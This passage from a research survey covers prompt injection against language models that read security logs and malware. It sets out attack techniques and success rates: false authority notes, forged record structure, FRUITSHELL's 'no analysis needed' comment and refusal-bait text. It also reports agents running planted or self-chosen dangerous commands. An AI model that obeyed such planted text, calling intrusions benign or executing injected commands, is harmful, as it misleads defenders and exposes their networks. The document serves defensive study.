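| Li and colleagues | Researchers add noise at rates of up to 25% | No deliberate removal by an attacker |
| Hadadi and colleagues | Software and its environment change | Messages that a new version no longer writes |

Adding events to a log is usually easier than writing arbitrary lines in it, because an ordinary user can open a file or log in and the system will generate the entry. Ndichu and colleagues assume this kind of access and rule out changes to the fixed wording of messages. Steverson and colleagues' generator was much less restricted, so their high evasion rates are less relevant to an intruder who can affect the log only through normal activity.

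Removing events normally requires control over the logging system. Ndichu and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks this control, as do Sun and colleagues, although an intruder with administrator rights might have it. Sun and colleagues suggest protecting logs with methods that reveal tampering. This would be a more direct defence than relying on the detector to flag a gap, because if an intruder deletes a whole session, the model has no events from it to score.

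## Text planted in logs read by language models

An intruder who cannot delete log entries can still choose some of the words in them. A web server records the address a visitor requests and the browser name sent with the request. A login service records attempted usernames, even for accounts that do not exist. Error messages often repeat the input that caused the error, so any user who can trigger an error can put text in the log, as Shah notes in *LogJack* (2026). Blocking a request does not remove its text from the log. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes laboratory demonstrations in which the text of blocked requests later misled AI agents.

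LogBERT discards the variable values in log messages, so text planted in them cannot reach it. A language-model detector often receives these values, because they may contain the only visible sign of an attack, such as a database command typed into a web form. An attack that gets the model to treat planted text as an instruction instead of evidence is called an indirect prompt injection.

### Why a model may obey a log entry

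In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the visitor's text to the database separately from the command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions and the log entry as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

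In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that language models infer the source of a text largely from its style, even though developers label each part of a prompt by source, such as the user or a tool. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to recognise which label surrounded a passage. When a passage written like a user's request was labelled as tool output, the classifiers usually identified it as the user's. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. In a related attack that used forged reasoning, rewriting the text in a different style while keeping its argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

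Planted text can change how a language model interprets the evidence of an intrusion while leaving all of that evidence in place. The small changes in Li's transfer tests instead push a record's numbers across a boundary. Rounding and random noise act on numbers, so they offer no protection against planted text. The attacker needs to know only that a language model reads the log, but must also have a field that accepts free text. The flow records in Li's tests contained only numbers and fixed categories, so this attack mainly threatens detectors that read logs and alerts.

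### GPT-4o mini as a log analyst

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on synthetic logs. Each condition had 120 malicious records and 80 benign ones, with fields and attack types modelled on CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15. A program planted text in one randomly chosen field of every malicious record. The model then labelled the record, summarised it or recommended a response. The assumed attacker had no account on the network and did not know the prompt. The model could not run commands, so a successful attack produced only bad advice.

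Pandey and Bhujang used four classes of planted text. Direct commands tell the model to ignore its instructions. False claims of authority imitate a note from the organisation's security staff. Forged structure imitates the markers that end a record, so the words after them look like an official verdict. Disguised commands are in plain text but have a prefix that makes them look like encoded data.

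In classification tasks, an attack succeeded if the model labelled a malicious record benign, and in recommendation tasks, if it advised against taking action. For summaries, success included cases where the model accepted the planted text, left out the attack or gave a benign verdict.

Direct commands never made the model label a malicious record benign, even without defences. False claims of authority did so for 82 of 120 records (68%). Forged structure made the model label only 17% of malicious records benign, but it corrupted 96% of summaries.

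Disguised commands had a success rate of zero in every task. The words were never actually encoded, so this is weak evidence about encoded text. Pandey and Bhujang report no test on malicious records without planted text, but the failures are a useful control because they show that GPT-4o mini could recognise the attacks when the added text had no effect.

Pandey and Bhujang's 96% figure for summaries uses a loose definition of success that includes summaries that soften their description of the attack, and they do not explain how they identified such summaries. They also report that none of the summaries corrupted by forged structure explicitly labelled the record benign, but their one published example contains the statement that the record had been classified as benign.

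### Marking, filtering and restricting

Pandey and Bhujang compared an undefended prompt with three defences. The simplest marks each field with tags and tells the model that the contents are untrusted data. The filtering defence also replaces phrases that look like planted instructions with a placeholder. The restricting defence marks the fields without filtering them, and limits the model's answer to a fixed label or a prewritten sentence. The table shows success rates for the two classes of planted text that worked best, and the last row gives averages over all four classes.

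| Task and planted text | No defence | Marking | Marking and filtering | Marking and restricting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
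| Recommendation, forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average, all tasks and classes | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

An attacker would prefer the most effective class of text for each task. With that choice, the average success rate over the three tasks is 68% without defences, 43% with marking, 30% with restricting and 26% with filtering. The published averages instead give equal weight to all classes, including those that hardly ever worked. Restricting does best in those averages only because it did better against direct commands, which were already weak.

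When planted text claimed false authority, restricting the model's answer to fixed labels did worse in classification than filtering the input. A filter can remove some false claims before the model reads them, whereas a restriction on the answer takes effect after the model has read the claim and perhaps accepted it. Pandey and Bhujang argue that the limited choice of labels then leads the model to choose benign more often. They did not test this explanation, and they call the choice binary although their method lists three labels: benign, suspicious and malicious.

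The timing explains why restricting cannot stop the attack, but not why it did worse than marking alone, which left the same claims in the prompt. Perhaps forcing uncertain answers into a fixed form turned some of them into benign labels. With 120 records per condition, chance could just about explain the gap between 22% and 33%, but probably not the one between 15% and 33%.

Filtering can also make summaries worse. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, direct commands corrupted 5% of summaries with marking alone and 15% with the filter added. The filter may have removed part of the evidence along with the planted command. David C also warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways.

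The study gives no false-positive rate for any defence. Pandey and Bhujang included the 80 benign records to expose a defence that labels everything malicious, which would score a perfect 0% in the table's classification rows but be useless to an operator. However, they published no results for these records. They also left the records unaltered, so the study does not test whether planted text can cause false alarms.

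The results come from one older model and from synthetic logs that lack the truncation and formatting errors of real ones. The attacker did not adapt to the model's answers or to the defences. Such results also become outdated quickly. Pandey and Bhujang's simulator, based on earlier research, predicted that direct commands would hide 92% of malicious records from an undefended model, but the real figure was zero.

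### Tests on other models and logs

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, found much higher success rates. They tested three production models on a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial. The attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across four goals, including hiding malicious activity and creating false positives. Even text spread over several entries, which can escape a filter that checks one entry at a time, succeeded 76.4% of the time. A combination of input filtering, stricter prompts and output checks reduced successful attacks by 90.4% but left a residual rate of 8.4%. Pandey and Bhujang did not test filtering and restricting together.

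The amount of other text in the prompt also matters. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested five small open models that summarised logs after a search step had selected relevant entries. The planted text was meant to make the summary direct analysts to an attacker's email address. When one of 10 log entries was planted, the attack succeeded in 60.4% of runs. With one in 50, the planted entry reached the model every time but the attack never succeeded, and with one in 100, the search step did not select the planted entry.

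Routine entries therefore diluted the planted text, much as they diluted suspicious events in NLLog. This gives operators little protection, because analysts investigating an incident often narrow the logs to a few suspicious entries. The overall success rate of 16.1% depends heavily on the mix of tests, because two of the nine conditions, both with sets of 10 entries, produced about 80% of the successes.

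Shah tested agents that diagnose faults in cloud systems, not intrusion detectors. Shah planted commands in 32 realistic log extracts and tried each extract five times on eight models. When the agents had permission to fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, ran the planted command in 86.2% of trials. The rate was 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from 2026. When the agents were told only to investigate and report, Llama's rate was 30% and every other model's was below 2%.

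Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result in Shah's tests, recognising the planted text in 72% of trials, but it ran other dangerous commands of its own in 19%. Even when the model recognised an attack, the surrounding log sometimes influenced what it did. Microsoft's commercial filter detected one of the 32 extracts and Google's detected none, although both detected the same planted text outside a log. Shah suggests that timestamps, service names and other log formatting make the text look legitimate to the filters.

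Recent models remain vulnerable to more elaborate forgeries. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested text that imitated both a user's style and the structure of a conversation. In a test with harmless tasks, such as managing email or a calendar, the forged text succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it succeeded 72.5% of the time. In a second test with malicious tasks, Claude Opus 5 complied with 29.7% of the planted requests and 28.6% of the same requests when they really came from the user. It seems to have refused the others because of their content rather than their source.

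These tests did not involve security logs, and the attacker could insert any characters into a tool's output. A logging system that alters or removes special characters might block some forged structure. Neither Shah nor Edelman and colleagues measured how often a 2026 model labels an intrusion benign because of planted text.

### Separating data from instructions

Language models lack a boundary between instructions and data, and several defences try to create one. *Spotlighting* transforms untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes three other defences that rely on training. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate channels and trains the model to follow only the instruction channel. Instruction Hierarchy trains a model to prioritise more trusted sources, and SecAlign trains a model to prefer answers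 that carry out the authorised task over answers that follow planted text.

Training against one kind of forgery may not protect a model from another. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to ignore misleading content, and it learned to handle new examples of that kind. Its accuracy on forged structure rose to at most 36% and did not improve on forgeries in the model's own conversation format. Training on forged structure did not protect against misleading content. Adversarial training on flow records can have the same limitation.

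*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang et al., 2026) instead changes how the model's attention treats untrusted text. The surrounding software labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the prompt's formatting. Each attention head learns a gate between 0 and 1 for each label during training. The gates multiply the head's attention weights on tokens with those labels, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to one. If a head gives equal weight to an instruction and a log entry, a gate of 1 on the instruction and 0.1 on the log entry changes the split from 50–50 to about 91–9. Other heads can still attend to the log entry, so the model can use it as evidence.

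Shilov and colleagues tested this defence against an attacker that learned from repeated attempts. On GPT-OSS-20B, the highest attack success rate was 97% without a defence, 85% with SecAlign and 10% with the gates. On Llama 3.3 70B, the corresponding rates were 99%, 82% and 1%. A white-box attack designed for the gates still reached a 50% success rate, but needed about three times as much computation as attacking the undefended model. These tests used general tasks for AI agents. The method would suit a log reader in one respect, because the log reader's software can already identify which text came from outside.

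A defence against planted instructions must not make the detector overlook evidence. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured whether models that resisted planted instructions still processed them as data, in tasks such as translating a document or listing the names in it. Without a defence, Llama 3.3 70B resisted 47.8% of the planted instructions and ignored the text in 3.5% of cases. With the SecAlign defence, it resisted 99.3% but ignored the text in 29%. None of the 48 combinations of models, settings and defences did well on both measures.

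Ignoring text is particularly risky in intrusion detection, because an attacker can plant text in the same field as an attack command. A detector that skips the field may miss both. The planted text is also evidence of an attack, since an ordinary web browser would not send a message to a security analyst.

Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, treat planted text as evidence and raise a high-priority alarm when they find it. In a test on 20 alerts with planted text, a rule-based filter caught 3, while a language model checking for signs of prompt injection caught 18. With so few alerts, the model's true detection rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. Gazani and colleagues did not report how many ordinary alerts either method would flag. One way to measure this is with NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of injections,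 which *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* describes.

Edelman and colleagues' detector instead compares the source indicated by a model's internal activity with the true source, which is available to the software. It separated clean conversations from successful forgeries almost perfectly, including in kinds of tasks absent from its training. If a model represented part of a log entry as a message from the user, such a detector could raise an alarm without a list of suspicious phrases. It would not detect planted text that the model correctly identifies as part of the log but still treats as true.

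In malware analysis, *ALIBI* (2026) found that a plausible but false account of a program's purpose could mislead models without giving them any command. A false note in a log saying that security staff have approved a connection could work similarly. Separating data from instructions would not solve this, because the model would also need to know who wrote the note. Pandey and Bhujang recommend recording where each field came from and requiring the model to cite specific fields for any benign verdict. They also recommend that people review serious cases, so that an intrusion is not dismissed on the basis of a model's summary alone.

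## What has been observed outside the laboratory

Outside researchers' tests, security companies have found text aimed at AI tools in real malware. The targets were tools that analyse suspicious files, not detectors that monitor network traffic. The discoveries are relevant to language models that read logs, which are vulnerable to planted text in the same way as those that analyse malware, but they are poor evidence about detectors that classify flow records.

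### Malware with messages for AI tools

*GuardBreaker*, published by the security company ESET in September 2026, describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to download and install more malware, and it contained a comment asking for help building a nuclear weapon. Comments do nothing when a script runs, so ESET concluded that the group wanted an AI scanner to refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code. In other recent attacks, the group's malware checked whether Wireshark and other analysis tools were running.

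If the model refuses to analyse the script, the malware may get through without being labelled benign, provided the surrounding software treats a missing verdict as a clean one. It is unclear whether this ever happened. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reports had not identified any model or product that the comment defeated.

Another attempt used fake error messages. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a backdoor for Apple computers that contains 38 fake system messages about expired tokens, full disks and repeated failures. They imitate the format of an AI analysis tool's prompts, apparently to make the tool abandon its work. SentinelLABS attributes the malware to a North Korea-aligned group with high confidence. The static scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks uploaded files with many security products,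 did not detect the file. But nothing links that failure to the fake messages, and SentinelLABS does not report that the messages fooled any AI tool.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, has surveyed such attempts more widely. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) examines them in 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, had a comment telling AI tools that the script only generated prime numbers and needed no analysis. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. Talos searches specifically for text of this kind, so the 84 samples do not show what share of malware contains it.

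According to Fetterman, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Because the figure comes from tests, it does not show that any company missed an infection because of planted text. Fetterman argues that such text is always detectable because it has to be readable. However, a filter must still recognise it, and the commercial filters in Shah's tests missed nearly all the text planted in logs.

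In June 2025, Check Point Research's *In the Wild* described an earlier, unfinished piece of malware containing a direct command to report that it was harmless. Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the command. GPT-4o mini also ignored direct commands in Pandey and Bhujang's classification tests. The later malware uses more varied methods. ESET mentions one software package that repeated a short sentence tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill a model's context window.

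### Attacks on deployed network detectors

There appears to be no public record of an intruder using gradients or a substitute model to evade a deployed network intrusion detector. The closest cases are exercises by researchers. PromptRiskDB's *Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic*, which reproduces a record from MITRE's ATLAS, describes one by the security company Palo Alto Networks. Its researchers built a detector of command traffic, through which malware receives orders from its operator, and trained it on data similar to that of the company's production model. They then queried this stand-in and adjusted their samples until they evaded it.

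AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the affected system as Palo Alto Networks' malware detection system, although the exercise used the stand-in rather than the production model. The stand-in performed similarly to the production model, so the attack might have transferred, but the record does not show that it did.

In another exercise, the same company's researchers evaded a convolutional network that recognises the domain names botnets generate to contact their operators. PromptRiskDB's *Botnet Domain Generation Algorithm (DGA) Detection Evasion* reports that a generic way of altering the names was enough to evade most such detectors. A third ATLAS record, also reproduced by PromptRiskDB, describes a transfer attack on an antimalware model. Researchers used gradients to craft malicious files against a substitute model, and most of the files evaded the target. But changing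 a file is a different problem from changing traffic, and none of these cases involved a hostile intruder.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) found similar problems with many supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning. Some were by academics with no malicious purpose, and others would not have achieved a real attacker's goals. Defenders could have largely prevented still others with existing measures outside machine learning.

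The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that intruders do not use these methods. A successful evasion raises no alarm, and if the victim discovers the intrusion later, the records may show the traffic but not how the intruder chose its size or timing. Proving that the intruder used a substitute model might require finding the model itself. Vendors also rarely publish details of their detectors or of the attacks those detectors missed. Planted text, by contrast, stays in the file, where an analyst can read it and infer its purpose, so it would be reported more often than gradient attacks even if both were equally common.

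If investigators recognised and published one in every hundred gradient or transfer attacks, there would be about a 60% chance that 50 attacks left no public record, but only about a 5% chance that 300 did. The lack of published cases would then be good evidence that there had been fewer than 300 attacks, but not that there had been fewer than 50. Nobody knows the real disclosure rate. There may also have been few attacks because there were few suitable targets.

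### Where Transformers and language models are in use

Some vendors use Transformers in detection. ESET's *Cybersecurity in an AI turbocharged era* reports that Transformer-based models contributed to the company's detection work in 2020–2021, but this does not establish that a Transformer classifies network traffic or makes the final decision.

Descriptions of network products are often less specific about design. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes using adversarial training for a machine-learning detector of command traffic. Netskope, which sells cloud and network security, describes using trained models for anomaly detection to supplement signatures and address filters. "Machine learning" and "anomaly detection" cover many designs, so these descriptions do not show whether either company uses a Transformer for the task.

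Language models are also used to investigate alarms and files. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites products including Microsoft's Copilot for Security and generative AI tools from Rapid7 and ReliaQuest. Fetterman reports that commercial and open-source tools increasingly send text from suspicious files to a language model. Another detector may have raised the first alarm, and the model then influences what happens to it.

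Vendors' documents show what a product can do but not how many customers rely on it. The low use of machine learning that Goldschmidt and Chudá reported predates most of these language-model products. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) examines how security staff view the integration of language models, the risks and their own readiness, but these views don't show how many networks use a language model to label traffic. The current adoption rate remains uncertain for both Transformers and language models.

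### Whether intruders would bother

Some researchers consider adversarial attacks on network detectors impractical. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) note that outsiders cannot normally query these internal systems, so access to their gradients is highly unrealistic. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that dynamic models, which change over time, are especially hard to attack. It also cites Apruzzese and colleagues from industry and academia, who could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients. However, their work was not mainly about network detectors, and it too could miss attacks that leave no evidence.

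Intruders also have simpler options that do not require a model of the detector. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) describes ransomware that turns off Windows Defender, Microsoft's built-in antivirus software. It also describes a fake recipe application whose valid-looking digital signature initially prevented static detection, although other checks then blocked the program. The backdoor in the SentinelLABS report hides its commands from network inspection by encrypting them and sending them through the messaging service Telegram.

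Unit 42 offers broader evidence that ordinary defences still work. Of 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, only 12 appeared on its customers' computers, and its products raised alerts for all 12. But many of the 405 were research code, and often the only connection to AI was that a language model had helped write the malware or that the filename mentioned ChatGPT. The study did not test whether malware could deceive an AI detector. Its data from customers' computers end in June 2025, more than a year before publication, so they do not cover the period after planted text became more common.

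*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients could still find adversarial inputs by making random changes and keeping the ones that work best. The attacker would need some way to measure success, which a network detector may not provide. But Li's random changes often fooled LLaMA3-8B without any feedback, so evasion could take little effort if operators used such an unstable model.

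Some security companies expect more deception because attackers can easily add text to a file. In 2025, Check Point Research predicted that such attempts would become more common as language models became part of security products, much as sandboxes, isolated environments for running suspicious programs, led to hundreds of evasion techniques. The cases from Talos, SentinelLABS and ESET are consistent with that prediction. The copied FRUITSHELL comment is particularly good evidence because several actors adopted the technique without developing anything themselves.

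Attempts to deceive language models have also appeared outside malware. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google and the security company Forcepoint found instructions for AI agents on public web pages. Google searched a collection of 2 to 3 billion pages a month. The evidence for logs and alerts is still the GhostJacking demonstration, which researchers from Tenet presented at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026. According to SecurityWeek, it targeted Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry. The demonstration did not test whether a detector would miss an intrusion.

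These companies sell protection against the threats they describe, which gives them a reason to emphasise the danger. But their published examples are real files that others can examine. The examples show that attackers try to deceive language models, not that they often succeed.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because planting text takes little effort. An attacker who would never train a substitute model might still copy a comment from another script. The argument that attackers will avoid adversarial methods because of the effort involved is strongest for white-box attacks on flow records and weakest for planted text in logs.

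### Refusals, benign verdicts and other detectors

ESET advises that no single language model should decide whether a file is safe, and that missing output should trigger further checks. BugsToday also warns that a refusal is not a clean verdict and should lead to escalation. Fetterman recommends building tools that treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. SentinelLABS goes further, saying developers should be prepared to keep hostile content away from the model entirely. That may be possible for some malware analysis, but a model that reads logs often needs the attacker's text to recognise the attack.

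A refusal does not prove that an attack has occurred. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* warns that a model's safety restrictions can disrupt a defender's investigation by accident as well as through an attacker's efforts. Security work involves malicious code and attack commands, so a defender's requests can resemble ones that a model should decline. Talos wants organisations to be able to choose restrictions that suit their work. This could reduce unnecessary refusals, but it would not stop planted text from producing a benign verdict.

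Sending every refusal to a person could also overwhelm analysts. If a detector received a million records a day and refused one in a thousand, reviewing the refusals at a minute each would take nearly 17 hours a day. An attacker could cause more refusals by planting provocative text in harmless requests. Another automated detector could check the refused records first, so that people review only those it is unsure about.

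Juraj Janosik, who leads ESET's AI work, says in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) that some additional detection layers may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) notes that signature rules and behaviour checks still work when planted text disrupts a language model. ESET's file-analysis service has four detection layers that each give a verdict, and the company says it cross-checks the results rather than letting one AI system decide alone.

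In PortSwigger's *New research shows how deep learning models trained for network intrusion detection*, a researcher gives the same advice for network detectors, calling deep-learning detectors fragile when used alone and suggesting combining them with a rule-based one. How much this helps depends on how often the two miss the same attacks. For example, when an alarm from either is enough, a learned detector that misses 30% of attacks and a rule-based one that misses 20% would together miss 6% if their errors were independent, but 20% if the learned detector also missed everything the rules missed.

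The two detectors' false alarms also add up. If each detector had a 1% false-positive rate and their errors were independent, the pair would raise nearly 20,000 false alarms per million benign records. *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection* (2025) found a related problem in malware detection. Training a model only on files that signatures had not already flagged made the whole system more robust to adversarial files, but poorly chosen signatures produced false positives that the model could not remove. Operators would therefore have to test the rules on their own benign activity as carefully as they test the model.
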